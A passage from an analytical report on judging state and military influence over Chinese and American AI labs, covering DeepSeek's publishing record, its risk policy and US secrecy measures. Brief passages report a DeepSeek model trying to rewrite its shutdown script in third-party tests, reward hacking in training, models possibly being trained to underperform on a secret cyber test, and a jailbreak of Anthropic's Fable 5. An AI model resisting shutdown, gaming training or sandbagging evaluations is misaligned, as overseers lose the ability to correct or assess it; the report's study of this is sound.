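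A refusal would be far more informative than a listing. If the ministry blocked exports of a lab's main model because it served national defence, or because the lab had trained it on sensitive state data, the ministry would confirm what outsiders can now only guess. But the ministry might not publish a refusal, and a lab that expected one might never apply.

### The inquiry into DeepSeek and Moonshot

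In September 2026, The Information's *China Probes DeepSeek, Moonshot Over Potential Data Leaks to Anthropic* reported that the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, was investigating DeepSeek and Moonshot. Anthropic had prompted the inquiry with a 154-page report published on 10 September. In it, the company accused seven Chinese labs of passing their customers' questions to its Claude models and collecting the answers. Training a model on a stronger model's answers is called distillation.

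The regulator summoned all seven labs but soon focused on DeepSeek and Moonshot, whose staff it questioned. It had not decided on a penalty, according to *China is investigating the AI labs Anthropic named* (Stan, 2026). The regulator licenses AI services in China, polices data leaving the country and can order companies to withdraw products without going to court first.

The evidence that this inquiry exists comes from one outlet's unnamed sources. One of the two reporters, Qianer Liu, has covered the subject before, having co-written the March 2025 article on DeepSeek's travel limits. But neither lab has commented, and Stan notes that The Next Web had not independently verified the report. Later articles mostly repeat the original report.

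Some of the retellings mention the military. The Russian state outlet Sputnik (2026), relaying Western press reports, wrote that Chinese officials feared sensitive military, police and company data had reached the Americans. The Israeli news site ynet (2026) wrote that some of the forwarded questions contained information about military facilities. A hurried reader could mistake these reports for proof that DeepSeek and Moonshot work for the Chinese army.

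The questions about military sites that the labs allegedly sent to Anthropic suggest, if anything, that the military did not control the labs. The questions came from users, so at most they show that somebody who knew about the sites, perhaps an officer, a building contractor or a curious neighbour, typed that knowledge into a chatbot. If the army had been directing the labs, it would have had good reason to stop them from sending such questions to an American company. Anthropic competes with the labs it accused, so its claims need some caution, and a lab could keep its military work on separate systems. But if the claims are right, nobody concerned with military security was closely supervising the labs' ordinary traffic.

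The regulator's choice of DeepSeek and Moonshot suggests that it cared mainly about the leaked data. Anthropic counted more than 151 million exchanges by Alibaba, against about 23 million by Moonshot and 12 million by DeepSeek, so Alibaba would have been the natural target if distillation itself had been the problem. Jing Yang, the other reporter on the story, said the regulator picked DeepSeek and Moonshot because of the examples in Anthropic's report.

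### Whether military-civil fusion makes the reviewing body irrelevant

These four cases involved a provincial government, a planning agency, a trade ministry and an internet regulator. No report mentions a military or intelligence agency taking part. The four bodies ordinarily protect technology and data and control companies, so those aims are the first explanations to consider.

A sceptic can reply that in China it hardly matters which body signs the order. Xi Jinping made military-civil fusion a national strategy in the 2010s, and it calls for civilian companies and the defence sector to share technology, people and facilities. The National Intelligence Law of 2017 obliges organisations and citizens to support state intelligence work. A trade ministry could therefore keep a model in the country while the army used it, and the lab could not lawfully refuse to help the intelligence services.

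This is a good reason to think military use is more likely at every Chinese lab than the reviews alone would suggest. It helps much less in judging a particular lab, because the policy and the law apply equally to DeepSeek and to a maker of consumer apps. A government can also have the power to demand help without using it. The US government has such a power under the Defense Production Act, but people don't infer from this that it already runs every American lab.

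The October draft prohibits exports of agents that serve national defence but makes it easy to release commercial models as open source. Chinese officials would have little reason to make this distinction in their export rules if they saw no difference between commercial and military AI, so the draft gives one way to test the sceptic's view. Zhao Qiuyan, a researcher at an industry website, told the state-owned Global Times that the scheme ties regulation to end use (*China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls*, 2026).

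The test is useful but limited. The ministry has an interest in assuring foreign customers that the models they buy are purely civilian. Its categories also apply only to exports, so the army remains free to use any model that the ministry lets foreigners download. The ban on exporting defence agents implies that officials believe someone in China is building them or soon will be, but it does not show who.

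The inquiry into DeepSeek and Moonshot counts against the strongest version of the sceptic's view, that fusion has merged the labs with the security services. If it had, Chinese officials should not have needed an American company's report to learn where the labs were sending sensitive questions. According to Sputnik, American agencies alleged on 8 September that Chinese labs were distilling American models, possibly with Beijing's knowledge. Even if that is true, the internet regulator seems not to have known what happened to the users' data.

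The sceptic is right that Anthropic could refuse the Pentagon's terms in public, while a Chinese lab would probably have to resist a similar demand in private. Anthropic's quarrel showed outsiders roughly how far the US military's control went, but the lack of a visible quarrel in China is very weak evidence that the army has asked for nothing.

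## Measuring whether a lab has stopped publishing

A government that took over a lab's research for military use would eventually have to stop the lab from publishing it. American and British physicists stopped publishing on nuclear fission early in the Second World War, when some of them were starting work on a bomb. So when reports of travel limits at DeepSeek appeared in March 2025, it was sensible to check whether the company had also stopped publishing.

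Anyone can check whether a lab has stopped publishing, because papers and models are dated and the check doesn't depend on anonymous sources. But it is easy to do badly, because labs publish in bursts and through several channels, and their reasons for publishing change from year to year.

### How to count

1. Choose a baseline period that ends before the event in question. It should cover at least one release cycle, the time a lab takes to get from one generation of model to the next. DeepSeek took seven months to get from V2 to V3 and sixteen to get from V3 to V4, so a three-month baseline would be useless.
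2. Count research papers, technical reports, releases of model weights, code and conference talks separately. A lab may stop one and carry on with the others.
3. Date each item by the month in which it first became public, wherever that was.
4. Score how much method each technical report discloses. A simple scale gives one point each for the model's architecture, its size, the sources of its training data, the computing power used, the later stages of training and the experiments that failed.
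5. Compare the author lists of successive reports and find out where the missing people went.
6. Repeat the count for similar labs over the same months.

The fourth step takes the most work, but it is needed to detect a lab that keeps publishing on schedule while disclosing less and less in its reports. DeepSeek's V3 report of December 2024 gave about 2.8 million chip-hours of training time and an estimated cost of $5.6 million. If a later report of the same length left these figures out, a simple count would not show the change.

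Test results need a separate score because they help customers more than rivals. An appendix to the technical report *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) contains several tables of them. In one, letting the model search in several steps beat a simpler retrieval method on 410 of 685 questions. A competitor would learn almost nothing from this about how to train such a model.

Small numbers also make a change of policy hard to detect. A lab that averages three major reports a year, released at random times, will publish one or none in about one year out of five without any change of policy. Comparing it with similar labs helps a little. Suppose one lab's papers fall from ten a year to four while its rivals' fall from ten to eight. Only four of the six missing papers then need an explanation specific to that lab.

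### DeepSeek before and after March 2025

The table covers DeepSeek's main language models and the code it published. It leaves out specialised models such as Prover-V2 and Math-V2, mathematical models whose weights DeepSeek released in May and November 2025.

| | March 2024 to February 2025 | March 2025 to February 2026 | March to early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main models with public weights | V2, V2.5, V3, R1 | V3-0324, R1-0528, V3.1, V3.1-Terminus, V3.2-Exp, V3.2 | V4 (preview in April, finished versions in July and August), V4.1-Flash, V4.1-Flash-1017 |
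| Full technical reports on them | V2, V3, R1 | V3.2 | V4, V4.1-Flash |
| Code, main examples | Training and storage software (February 2025) | Software for V3.2-Exp's attention method (September 2025) | DeepSeek Harness (August), components for Huawei chips (September and October), DeepInfer (December) |

DeepSeek kept publishing after the travel limits began. It released V3-0324, an updated V3, in the same month that The Information reported the limits. Over the following year it released six sets of main-model weights, up from four the year before.

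The number of full reports DeepSeek published on its main models did fall, from three in the baseline year to one in the next, not counting a short paper released with the experimental V3.2-Exp. The release cycle explains this better than secrecy does. Most of the second year's models were updates. For example, DeepSeek made V3.1 by training V3 on more than 800 billion further tokens (fragments of words), so there was no new architecture to describe. DeepSeek published a full report with its new generation of models in April 2026.

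The baseline also ends with a burst of releases that makes DeepSeek's earlier publishing rate look higher than it usually was. In the last week of February 2025, the company published a piece of its infrastructure code almost every day, and any company would look quieter after that.

DeepSeek also kept publishing research papers. In May 2025 it posted one on what it had learned about hardware from training V3, and on December 31 it posted another on a new way of connecting a model's layers. In September 2025 the journal *Nature* published its R1 paper, which had been public since January. That paper belongs in the baseline period, when DeepSeek did the work, and an observer who dated it by the journal would mistake the delay from peer review for continued openness. But the reviewed version added an estimate that R1's reasoning training had cost $294,000, so DeepSeek did disclose new information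 about R1 after the travel limits.

A lab that is still publishing can look as if it has stopped if someone checks only one site for its reports. DeepSeek put the V4 report on the model's download page in April 2026 but did not post it until June on arXiv, the server where AI researchers usually share papers before review. In September, *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026), which describes another model, still cited V4 by its download page. Someone who searched only arXiv for main-model reports in May would have found the V3.2 report from December and nothing later, and might have announced that DeepSeek had released no such report for five months.

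Counting version numbers can make a lab look busier than it is. DeepSeek (2026) stated in its Chinese change log that the V4-Flash of 31 July had the same structure and size as the April preview and that only the later stages of training were new. Dates can also differ by a day, a problem that counting by month avoids. vLLM's *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash*, a guide to running the model, gives 9 September as the launch date, while DeepSeek's new prices took effect on the 10th.

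The V4.1-Flash report is the best evidence on whether DeepSeek still publishes its methods, because DeepSeek wrote it eighteen months after the travel limits. The launch announcement linked to both the weights and the report, and described a new architecture with 552 billion parameters, of which 8 billion are active when the model reads and 16 billion when it writes (DeepSeek, 2026). According to TNW's *DeepSeek launches V4.1-Flash and retires V4-Pro, its flagship model*, the report describes reward hacking, in which a model earns high marks in training by cheating at the task. DeepSeek could easily have left that out if it wanted to disclose as little as possible.

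DeepSeek has never released its training data, so it would have lost a point for data both before and after March 2025. The travel limits therefore can't have caused that loss.

The code is a more complicated case, and a fair count would record it as a partial release. On 1 December 2026 DeepSeek released the part of DeepInfer, its software for running models, that works on Huawei's Ascend chips (叶, 2026, *DeepSeek开源生产级昇腾推理代码*). The company had already used it to serve large numbers of V4.1-Flash users. But Zhong Xinlong, a researcher at the CCID institute, told 崔 (2026), in *热点回应丨DeepSeek再开源 国产算力再提速*, that some parts of a complete online service were not yet all public, including the distributed cache and the software that balances work between copies of the model.

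The release also doesn't prove that DeepSeek is independent of the state. Beijing wants Chinese companies to use Chinese chips, and Zhong expects the code to help other chipmakers too, so a lab that did exactly what the government wanted might well have published it.

### Who signs the reports, and who speaks abroad

If a state moved a lab's best engineers to secret work, their names might disappear from the lab's reports. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on how models work internally, reproduces enough of the V2 and V4 author lists to compare the main alphabetical lists from A to Guowei Li. That range includes 19 people in the V2 report and 35 in the V4 report. Fourteen of the 19 are also in the V4 list.

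Five are missing, but that is a weak reason to suspect a secret programme. One, Fuli Luo, had gone to work on AI at the phone maker Xiaomi. Another was still first on the V3.2 list in December 2025, which *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) reproduces. Others may appear in another part of the V4 list, since DeepSeek has at times listed data annotators separately from engineers. Being on the list does not prove that someone stayed, either, because DeepSeek's V3 report credits people who had already left and marks them with an asterisk.

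The growth of the list is stronger evidence against secrecy. DeepSeek almost doubled the number of people it named in this part of the alphabet while the government was reportedly adding AI specialists to a travel-restriction list. An agency that wanted to hide who worked on the models would presumably have started by removing their names. Still, DeepSeek has roughly tripled its staff since early 2025, to nearly 400 by one estimate, and a small secret team could go unnoticed in a company that large.

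Talks abroad should be the most sensitive measure, because a researcher who cannot travel can still publish but cannot easily speak in person at a foreign conference. The public record does not show whether DeepSeek employees did so between March 2025 and December 2026. A paper on attention methods by DeepSeek and university researchers won a best-paper award at a language-technology conference in Vienna in July 2025, but a co-author from Peking University could have given the talk. The hardware paper was part of a conference in Tokyo in June 2025, and its authors all worked at DeepSeek, but authors can sometimes present by video.

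DeepSeek still appeared in public in China, where Deli Chen, one of its senior researchers, spoke at the World Internet Conference in Wuzhen in November 2025. To find out about talks abroad, an observer would have to check conference programmes and recordings and ask organisers who attended. A run of accepted papers presented only by university co-authors or by video would suggest that the travel rule was working, but would provide very little evidence about military work.

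### Why labs go quiet without being ordered to

Even if the count had shown that DeepSeek stopped publishing, that would have been weak evidence of state or military control, because labs not known to be under orders to restrict publication have also held back papers. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported, citing current and former researchers, that Google DeepMind had made it harder to publish and was holding back "strategic" papers on generative AI for six months. The researchers said the reason was competition. If DeepSeek had introduced the same delay that month, its papers would have largely stopped appearing just after the travel limits began, and many people would have blamed the army.

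OpenAI tightened its internal security at about the same time. The Financial Times reported in July 2025 that the company was restricting sensitive projects to small groups of staff, keeping some technology on offline computers and using fingerprint checks to control access to certain rooms. It had sped up this work after accusing DeepSeek of copying its models. These measures do not ban publication, but a company that keeps a project secret from most of its own engineers is unlikely to publish a paper about it.

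The Foundation Model Transparency Index, in which academic researchers score developers on what they disclose, shows how widespread the trend is. The average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in December 2025. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image company Midjourney scored 14 each. Part of the fall may come from new indicators and newly added companies, but the index is still useful as a rough base rate. DeepSeek was among the companies added in 2025, so it has no earlier score for comparison.

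Safety measures can also cause gaps in releases. *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* (刘, 2026) reports that OpenAI had paused internal training to meet its safety standards and that Anthropic had postponed the first stage of training its next model from November 2026 to January 2027. An outsider counting releases may later see a gap at either company and would be wrong to read it as a sign of military work.

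In November 2026, Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max without its weights, while Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro. Moonshot's release suggests that the Chinese state had not ordered every leading lab to keep its best model closed. Alibaba also has a commercial reason to withhold weights, because it rents out computing power and can charge for access to its models. It had already kept Qwen3-Max closed in 2025, well before the July 2026 talks on model exports.

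DeepSeek also has growing commercial reasons to publish less. In 2024 it said it was concentrating on research and had no immediate plans to make money. In May 2026 it raised $7 billion from investors, and by July it was reportedly preparing to sell shares to the public. In November, according to DeepSeek's *Change Log* (2026), it began selling developers access to the web search, file reading and other features of its app. Engineers who build such products have less time to write papers, and investors may question why the company gives its best work away. If DeepSeek stops publishing in 2027, these commercial reasons should be considered before military ones.

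### DeepSeek's policy on withholding weights

On 3 December 2026, DeepSeek for the first time set out conditions under which it would not release a model's weights, in a 12-page summary of its policy on systemic risk (the risk of harm on a very large scale). It opened the summary by saying it still believed in open weights.

每日经济新闻's *DeepSeek发布AI系统性风险管理政策* (2026) quotes DeepSeek's stated reason, which is that models have become much more capable and a growing body of research suggests the most advanced ones may already be able to cause systemic harm. Open weights make this risk harder to manage because, as 刘 explains, the company loses much of its control over a model once people have downloaded it. The downloaded weights do not include the safety filters that run on DeepSeek's own servers.

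DeepSeek will therefore test every model it plans to release openly without those filters, in four areas:

- cyberattacks
- chemical and biological weapons
- harmful manipulation, such as deceiving large numbers of people
- loss of control, in which people can no longer steer or shut down the system.

DeepSeek rates the model in each area by comparing it with other models available at the time. A model at L1 is weaker than the strongest open-weight model, and DeepSeek can release it after ordinary checks. A model at L2 matches or beats the strongest open-weight model but falls short of the best closed ones. DeepSeek must then compare the remaining danger with its red lines, which are risks it regards as unacceptable. According to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026), it must also take measures to reduce the risk, test the model without filters, consider a gradual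 release, and get approval from its ethics committee.

L3 covers models that match or beat the best closed models in any of the four areas. DeepSeek will keep such a model's weights private unless the analysis shows a safety margin below the red lines. The company records that margin internally and has not promised to publish the full analysis. According to 凤凰网科技's *DeepSeek披露AI系统性风险管理政策，设模型开源红线* (2026), if the remaining risk is unacceptable, the company can pause the release, switch to another version or remove the dangerous ability.

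Independent tests support the safety reason. ChinaTechNews reports that about a week earlier, the safety organisation Concordia AI had published tests in which a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its shutdown script 40 per cent of the time without the provider's filters and 12 per cent with them. DeepSeek drew its red lines from a framework that Concordia wrote with the Shanghai AI Laboratory.

DeepSeek's models had also become much better at hacking. On CyberGym, a test of cybersecurity skill, the company reported 76.7 for V4-Flash in July 2026 and 88.1 for V4.1-Flash in September. TNW notes that the later score was higher than that of any rival listed alongside it. If DeepSeek had applied the December rules then and used CyberGym to measure risk, V4.1-Flash would probably have been an L3 model for cyberattacks. DeepSeek released its weights, so the new policy could change what outsiders can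 download.

The document soon disappeared from DeepSeek's website, as 观察者网's *DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源* (2026) reported on 4 December, but other people had saved copies. The company may have withdrawn it to fix an error, because developers were taking it as the end of open weights, or because an official objected. If it comes back, an observer should compare the new text with the saved copies, especially the passages on who approves a release.

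### Telling a safety reason from a state order

As of early December 2026, no public report documents a state order telling a Chinese AI lab to stop publishing papers or to withhold a model's weights. Officials have discussed limits with the labs and drafted export rules, but DeepSeek and others have kept publishing. A secret order is possible, but if DeepSeek received one in 2025, it either covered very little or had almost no effect on what the company released.

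The next time DeepSeek withholds a model, the decision will be harder to interpret, because the company could cite safety while acting on a state order. The danger it cites may not reveal much about the real reason. Chinese officials also worry about cyberattacks, so both the company and the state would have a reason to withhold a model that is very good at hacking. Continued foreign access through DeepSeek's website wouldn't reveal much either, because the draft export rules also allow it.

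DeepSeek's levels are a better test because they depend on what other labs have released. For example, DeepSeek might withhold an L2 model because it is better at hacking than any open-weight rival. If Moonshot then released an open-weight model that was even better at hacking, DeepSeek's model would drop to L1 in that area, and its policy would no longer justify keeping the weights private. If DeepSeek still withheld them, the most likely reason would be money or an order from the state.

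Outsiders can partly check the claim that a model is being kept closed for safety by comparing the hosted model with the strongest downloadable one. The filters on DeepSeek's servers will make its model look somewhat safer than it is, so a model that seems harmless online may still be dangerous without them. But if the hosted model is also plainly weaker than the downloadable one at ordinary programming and science, the safety case for keeping it closed is hard to believe.

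The technical report is also worth watching. DeepSeek worries about releasing weights because anyone can run them without its filters, but that concern applies much less to a paper on the model's architecture. If DeepSeek withheld the weights but explained its methods in the usual detail, the safety reason would be believable. If it withheld the paper too, competition or a state order would become more likely, though Google DeepMind's publication delays are a reason to consider competition first.

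An order to stop publishing should also be visible at other companies. Labs that apply their own safety rules will hold back different models at different times, since their models differ in strength. If Alibaba, Moonshot and DeepSeek all stopped releasing weights in the same fortnight, including weights for small and harmless models, the likely explanation would be a common instruction, though it might come from the Commerce Ministry rather than the army. If the labs kept supplying the weights to Chinese customers, that would point more clearly to export control, because a model too dangerous to release abroad would be about as dangerous in China.

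V4.1-Pro may be the first real case. DeepSeek mentioned this larger model in September, when it began replacing V4-Pro with V4.1-Flash, and had not released it by early December. Three months is a short wait compared with its earlier release cycles. If V4.1-Pro is stronger than V4.1-Flash, it may well reach L3, and if it has at least 2 trillion parameters (V4-Pro had 1.6 trillion), it could also need an export licence under the October draft. DeepSeek could then have safety and legal reasons to keep the weights private, in addition to whatever its new investors would prefer.

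## Judging American secrecy rules and proposals to classify AI research

The United States publishes the laws under which its officials can impose secrecy, even when the officials do not say how they are using them. This gives outsiders who notice an American lab becoming more secretive an advantage over those who study DeepSeek. Congress and successive presidents wrote these laws for government documents, nuclear weapons, patents and exports. None gives officials a general power to make a private company's AI research secret.

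A report that Washington has "classified AI" could therefore mean several things. In 2026 the government classified a test for AI models, and for eighteen days it restricted who could use two of Anthropic's models. Neither step made a lab's research secret, though one would expect such secrecy if the armed forces or intelligence agencies were taking over that research.

### What officials can make secret

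Ordinary classification is the system behind the labels "confidential", "secret" and "top secret". Its rules come from Executive Order 13526, which Barack Obama signed in 2009. An official can classify information only if the government owns or controls it, or if it was produced by or for the government. The official must also be able to describe the damage that disclosure would do to national security. The order forbids classifying basic scientific research that has no clear connection to national security, and it forbids classifying anything to restrain competition.

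A training method that OpenAI's engineers invent with the company's own money does not meet the ownership condition, however dangerous it may be. But the government can classify work it pays for, so a lab with a defence contract may do some secret work while the rest of the company is unaffected. The government can also classify its own findings about a lab's model. If an agency tests the model and shares secret results with the lab, the engineers who read them will need security clearances. An American lab may therefore have cleared staff and a secure room only because the government tested its model, just as a Chinese lab may have a few secret-related personnel because of a single contract.

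Nuclear information is the main exception to the ownership condition. The Atomic Energy Act, which Congress passed in 1946 and rewrote in 1954, restricts all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, and on the production of plutonium or enriched uranium, unless the government has declassified it. The restriction applies no matter who produced the data and even if no official has seen it. Lawyers call such information "born secret" because it is restricted from the moment someone creates it, even if that person is a physicist working out a bomb design at home.

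The Act covers only nuclear subjects, so a new way of training language models is not born secret. A model's answer might be born secret if it contained a nuclear weapon design that the government had never declassified. Congress could pass a similar law for AI but would struggle to define what it covered. Few people outside the nuclear industry need to know how to build a hydrogen bomb, whereas the methods that make a model good at breaking into computers are largely the ones that make it good at ordinary programming.

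Patent law also applies to private inventors who have never taken government money. Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, the Patent Office shows defence agencies any application that might bear on national security. If an agency concludes that publication would be harmful, the office must withhold the patent and order the inventor to keep the invention secret. An inventor who discloses it can lose the patent and go to prison for up to two years. The orders last a year, but agencies can renew them indefinitely. The Federation of American Scientists, which collects the Patent Office's figures, counted 6,057 orders in force at the end of the 2022 fiscal year. The total doesn't show how many concern AI, and a lab can avoid the system by not applying for a patent. Many AI methods are trade secrets or appear in papers, so patent secrecy is a poor explanation for a lab's silence.

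Under export controls, the Commerce Department can require a company to get a licence before it sends controlled technology abroad or reveals it to a foreign national inside the United States. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that such a disclosure is called a "deemed export" because the law treats it as a shipment to the person's home country. Published technology generally falls outside these rules. A company might therefore need a licence to show an unpublished method to a Chinese engineer in its American office, but not to post the method online, where people in China could read it.

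Few AI methods are on the export control lists. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that would have added the weights of the most advanced models, but the Trump administration rescinded it that May. If a future rule covered a lab's main research, the lab might have to move its foreign staff to other projects. Their names would then disappear from its technical reports, and an outsider comparing author lists could easily mistake compliance with a trade rule for a secret military programme.

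### The Progressive case

The best-known attempt to stop the publication of private technical work began in 1979, when the US government sued *The Progressive*, a political magazine in Wisconsin, under the Atomic Energy Act. The magazine planned to print an article by Howard Morland, a freelance journalist, on how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland had worked this out from unclassified documents, interviews and visits to weapons plants.

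American courts are very reluctant to impose prior restraint, which means blocking publication in advance. In 1971 the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a classified history of the Vietnam War, because the government had not justified the restraint. In March 1979 Judge Robert Warren nonetheless issued an injunction against *The Progressive*, finding that its article could cause grave, direct, immediate and irreparable harm. He reasoned that wrongly silencing the magazine would damage the freedom of the press, but wrongly letting it publish might lead to nuclear war.

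The injunction lasted about six months. In September a Wisconsin newspaper printed a letter from Charles Hansen, a computer programmer, that revealed much the same information. The government dropped its case the next day, and *The Progressive* ran the article in its November issue. The appeals court never ruled, so nobody knows whether the born-secret rule would survive a constitutional challenge.

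The government would find it much harder to stop an AI paper. It would have no statute like the Atomic Energy Act to rely on, and it would have to show that publishing, for example, a more efficient way to train models would lead directly and immediately to a disaster. The government could still win, however. A judge did stop a magazine from publishing in this case, and another might do the same if a paper contained working instructions for shutting down the power grid.

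Model weights may not count as speech, because they are files of numbers. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, regards the question as open but argues that any system for licensing weights should include free-speech protections.

The government can secure silence far more easily by agreement. Frank Snepp, a former CIA officer, had signed a promise to let the agency review anything he wrote about it, but he published a book without submitting it. In 1980 the Supreme Court let the government take his profits, even though it had not claimed in the case that the book contained any classified information. AI researchers who accept clearances will usually sign similar promises. So if an American lab falls silent for the government's sake, the most likely reason is that the lab or its staff agreed to, perhaps in a contract. A court order would probably leave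 a public trace, since the lab could fight it.

### Proposals to make AI research secret

The people who want AI research to be more secret have different reasons, which would lead to different rules.

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to help the United States win a race to develop artificial general intelligence, meaning AI as capable as people across a wide range of tasks. It wanted Congress to give AI, cloud and data-centre companies long-term government contracts, and the Pentagon to give AI equipment top priority for supplies. The commission did not specify how secret the work would be, but officials could classify research that companies did for the government under those contracts without a new law, because it would meet the ownership condition for classification.

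Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, was more worried about theft. In *Situational Awareness* (2024) he argued that American labs were protecting their most important discoveries so badly that China could steal them. He wanted researchers to have security clearances and work in rooms built for handling secrets, and he wanted their models kept on computers cut off from the internet. He accepted that staff would face constant monitoring and have less freedom to leave. He expected the government to be running some kind of AI project by 2027 or 2028.

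A lab that followed this advice would show nearly every marker that outsiders look for, including limits on its staff and a sharp drop in publications, even if the military had never asked it for anything. If the government later took over the lab, outsiders would see very little change, so the markers would be least useful when the takeover happened.

Other proposals would use classification to slow dangerous research. Mark and Scher examined the idea in 2025 and raised the First Amendment, which protects free speech, as an objection. The objection is serious because private companies and universities do most of this research, and the government would be asking courts to approve a kind of prior restraint that was legally doubtful even for the hydrogen bomb. Secrecy is also a strange way to slow research, because it keeps a discovery from rivals but lets the people who made it carry on working,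 and classified programmes are often well funded.

An observer might be able to tell these motives apart by looking at what else happened to the labs. If officials wanted to slow a dangerous line of research, they would restrict it at every lab, including those with no military customers, and spending on it should fall. If they wanted to win a race, the work would become secret while the labs' budgets and chip supplies grew. If they feared theft, they would guard the buildings and staff but might still let the lab sell the finished product.

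Official policy in 2026 has mostly been of this last kind. On 5 June, Donald Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum-11, which tells defence, energy and intelligence officials to help companies secure their data centres and most advanced technology. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), that help could include joint research and development. This provision is the most likely to lead to classified research, because the government could claim a share of whatever a joint project produced. The memorandum also calls for the best models to be widely available to national security staff, which is a plan to use the labs' products.

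In 2026, Congress has mainly debated model releases. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* describes two bills, the FRONTIER Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, as early attempts to deal with the risks of frontier models. The think tank wants the president to have a temporary power to restrict a model, subject to public disclosure and court review. Such a law would let officials hold back a finished model but would not restrict the research behind it.

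### What the government restricted in 2026

| Date in 2026 | Step | What officials kept secret or restricted |
|---|---|---|
| 2 June | Executive Order 14409 | The test of a model's cyber capability, and the threshold |
| 12 June | Commerce Department's letter to Anthropic | Access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 by foreign nationals |
| 26 June | Second letter to Anthropic, and a request to OpenAI | Access to Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 for anyone except approved partners |
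| 30 June | Third letter to Anthropic | Nothing (it withdrew the controls) |
| 1 August | Completion of the review framework (announced on 3 August) | The terms of the review, which are unclassified but unpublished |

### Executive Order 14409 and its framework

The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the federal cybersecurity agency 60 days to create a classified way of measuring how good AI models are at cyber operations. They also had to set the threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides whether a particular model has crossed it, after consulting the White House's cyber and science advisers and other officials.

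The same agencies had to design a voluntary framework for developers. Under it, a company can ask whether a model it is still developing is covered. If it is, the company can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "trusted partners", whom the company and the government choose together. These partners may have the model for some time before the public does, so the government could get access much earlier than 30 days before public release, the timing news reports often give. The order states that nothing in this part authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models.

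Officials have a good reason to keep the test secret. If they published the questions, a lab could train its model to do badly on them and avoid the label. Hostile hackers could also learn which abilities the NSA considered most dangerous. But because the test is secret, a company cannot work out for itself whether its model is covered, and has to ask.

The NSA's role is more unusual. *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), from the law firm Ropes & Gray, calls putting an intelligence agency in charge of evaluating commercial AI a significant choice. Reports of the Chinese reviews mentioned no military or intelligence agency, so by the same test the American review looks more like the work of a security state. A reader who would be alarmed by a Chinese intelligence agency testing every new DeepSeek model should apply the same standard to the NSA.

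Still, the director's power under the order is narrow. He can decide that a model is covered, but he cannot take a lab's chips or tell its engineers what to build. The NSA is also a natural choice for the job because it knows more about breaking into computers than any civilian agency does, though that knowledge makes it a likely user of the models it tests. The order does call for limits on how the government uses a model during the preview, but any limits the agencies have agreed on are in the unpublished framework.

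After the order, less information about American models became public, and the reduction came from the government rather than the labs. According to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, the Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's testing unit, to pause its public reports on models while agencies put the order into effect. A count of the labs' own papers would miss this change. The pause also shows that a government can make its own testing secret while leaving companies free to publish.

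On 3 August an unnamed White House official confirmed that the framework was finished. The official said it was unclassified but added "that doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone", according to Protect Democracy's *Office of the National Cyber Director Complaint* (2026). The next day, officials went through it with Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and some smaller companies, as Forlini (2026) reported in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*. Uninvited companies and American allies have had to guess at its contents, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, when Conner's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* (2026) listed what outsiders did not know about it, including which models it covers.

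One detail that did leak out, reported in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026), is that the framework exempts open-weight models. *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？* (高, 2026) cites two people with knowledge of the meeting, who said that government advisers had told the companies they would not test such models for now. If the government had been trying to make frontier research secret, it would have started with the models that anyone can download and take apart. The exemption may have had more to do with lobbying by companies such as Nvidia, which favours open models and whose staff attended the meeting. Even so, officials determined to hide American methods would have been unlikely to agree to it.

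### The order against Fable and Mythos

Ten days after Trump signed the executive order, the government used a much stronger power. Anthropic had just released Fable 5, a public model with safeguards against use in hacking, and was about to offer selected organisations Mythos 5, the same model without some of those safeguards. At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, the company received a letter from the Commerce Department that barred all foreign nationals from using either model, wherever they were. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) notes that the ban included its own foreign employees. Anthropic complied by switching both models off for everyone, which took ninety minutes, according to Protect Democracy.

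Officials gave Anthropic no details of their concern in the letter. The company understood that someone had shown them a "jailbreak", a way of getting round Fable's safeguards. Anthropic said the technique amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws, and that other public models could find the same minor vulnerabilities. The company had an interest in playing the problem down, but the government let Fable return after Anthropic added a safeguard against that technique, which suggests that the jailbreak was the officials' actual concern.

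The letter was a type the Commerce Department uses to tell a single company privately that it now needs a licence. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, the department has sent such letters fairly regularly about chip sales to particular customers in China. It had never before used one to cut off all foreigners, including those living in the United States.

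The department based the letter partly on a rule about "military-intelligence end uses", which concerns foreign intelligence services, in countries such as China and Russia, getting American technology. A quick reader could mistake the phrase for a sign that American intelligence wanted the models for itself. Harvard Law Review's essay points out that officials applied the rule to all foreigners anyway and never identified a military use.

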